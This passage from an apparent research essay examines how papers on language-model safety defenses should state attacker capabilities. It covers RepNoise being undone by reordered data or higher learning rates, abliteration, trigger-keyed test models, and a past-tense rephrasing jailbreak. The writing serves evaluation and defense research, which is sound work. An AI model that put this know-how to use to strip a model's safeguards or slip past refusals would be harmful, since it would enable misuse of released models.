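The time limit is harder to transfer to open-weight models. Fifteen minutes is useful to a shop owner because an alarm or a guard may interrupt the burglar, but nobody interrupts someone who is fine-tuning a downloaded model. A claim that a defense withstands 500 training steps is therefore a claim about cost, and readers need to know the price of training beyond that point. If each additional step costs a few cents, the rating has little practical value even if it is correct.

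RepNoise shows how to rewrite a claim in this way. Its developers, as Qi and colleagues report, say that it deletes harmful information from the model, so that fine-tuning cannot easily bring it back. Later tests recovered the behavior with harmless data, so the part about removing information has to go. A version that matches the published tests would read roughly as follows:

> RepNoise kept the average harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B-chat at or below 0.13 after one pass of fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The examples came in a fixed order, and the learning rate was 3, 6 or 8 × 10⁻⁵. About three quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data for the defense and the attack. Higher learning rates can defeat the method. The tests do not cover pruning or other edits to the weights, and do not show that the model is safe to release.

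Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test questions overlapped with the data used to train and attack the model, so the score may be a poor measure of how the defense performs on questions it has not seen.

This version accurately describes an experiment, but it is hard to find a real attacker who fits it. Someone who has the weights can shuffle the data or change the learning rate. A fine-tuning service could impose real barriers by fixing the learning rate and allowing only one pass over the data. Its customers could still reorder their examples before uploading them and submit the job several times, which is enough to defeat RepNoise at the two higher learning rates.

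The service could allow only the lowest rate, but it would also have to use the RepNoise team's own training program, because with a standard program the defended model did no better than an undefended one. Qi and colleagues report that the team's program calculates the loss incorrectly by including the prompt and the padding that makes all examples equally long. No provider would choose such a program for its customers. The rewritten claim is therefore best read as a research finding about one kind of training, and it does not clearly apply to any deployment.

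### Would complete bundles stall research?

A researcher might object that every defense for open-weight models is bound to fail under this procedure. Someone who downloads a model can use every known form of tampering, and Hossain and colleagues found an attack that worked on each of the 21 models they tested. If all defenses fail, reviewers can't tell a promising idea from a useless one, and researchers may give up on the problem. Schwinn and colleagues write that unconstrained attackers can typically bypass any defense, and are therefore better suited to checking an evaluation than to representing a realistic threat.

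The objection does not apply to every coherent set of capabilities, because many sets include only a few. A chat user and a third party who plants text both cannot edit the victim's model, and defenses can make progress against them. The objection is also weaker if researchers measure the resources an attack requires. DLR-Lock did not stop fine-tuning, but Sakamoto and colleagues reported that it multiplied the computation required by at least 6.4, and another team could try to improve on that figure.

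The objection is partly right, though, when the attacker downloads the weights and misuses them. A test that every defense fails can inform a decision about release, but researchers need easier problems to decide which idea to develop further.

Rando and colleagues make the case with the history of image classifiers. The rule that an attacker may change each pixel only slightly was artificial, but it gave researchers a precise problem for comparing methods. Even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully scoped problems, they are unlikely to make progress on the vaguer ones that language models raise.

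Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar position. They define an attacker's capability by knowledge, constraints and computational effort, and want researchers to study parts of the problem in isolation. They suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than it can judge harm in general. They also suggest measuring how much an attack raises the probability of a chosen answer, which requires no judge.

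Their most useful proposal is a model that refuses to reveal a key unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The researchers who build it know that a working prompt exists. In the notation used earlier, R(S), the success rate of the best possible attack, is 1 for anyone who can type the trigger. If an attack finds nothing, the whole shortfall is a search gap:

R(S) − r(S) = 1 − 0 = 1

With an ordinary model, nobody could tell whether the same failure came from a weak attack or a strong defense. An experiment like this can show whether a search method is good enough to trust in other tests, though it can't show that any product is safe.

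Schwinn and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Real attackers face whole systems with filters and monitoring, so researchers who study one part may overlook weaknesses that appear only when the parts interact. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes sometimes failed when the colors changed. Similarly, people found that they could jailbreak most leading language models of the time by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Success on a simplified problem could therefore create a false sense of security. Models may also improve so quickly that results on small, isolated problems become obsolete.

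These are good reasons to keep studying complete systems, but weaker reasons to abandon simplified problems. Schwinn and colleagues present their approach as a complement to studying complete systems. People misread the pixel rule mainly by treating resistance to small changes as security, and an accurate label would have prevented much of that. The past-tense discovery is more troubling because it suggests that a research program can search in the wrong place for years. A field that worked only on simplified problems would probably have made that discovery later.

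### How to label a simplified problem

Rando and colleagues ask every paper to state whether it studies a real-world vulnerability or aims at scientific understanding, and want reviewers to judge it accordingly. Defense papers can avoid false claims about attackers by stating restrictions as part of the method. For example, "The attacker cannot fine-tune the model" is false of anyone who has the weights, but a paper can truthfully say "The experiment keeps the weights fixed." The decoy defense against abliteration would pass the coherence test if its developers dropped the assumption that the attacker never fine-tunes and said instead that they measure resistance to abliteration alone.

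The label must also make clear that success on the simplified problem is necessary for security but not sufficient. This caveat belongs in the abstract as well as the threat-model section, because developers and policymakers who quote a result often read only the abstract.

A defense paper can also test against one realistic attacker, even if the defense fails. Qi and colleagues note that protection against weaker threats, such as a company accidentally damaging the safeguards while fine-tuning on harmless data, still counts as progress if the paper says which threat it addresses. A team could then report that its method preserves refusals during ordinary fine-tuning, slows a deliberate attacker by a factor of three and does nothing against abliteration.

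AISI's summary of its October 2026 work on open-weight protein models comes close to specifying a coherent set of attacker capabilities. AISI describes filtering the training data as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". From that sentence alone, a developer learns that the safeguard works on the model as released, but that someone who downloads and fine-tunes the model may be able to undo it.
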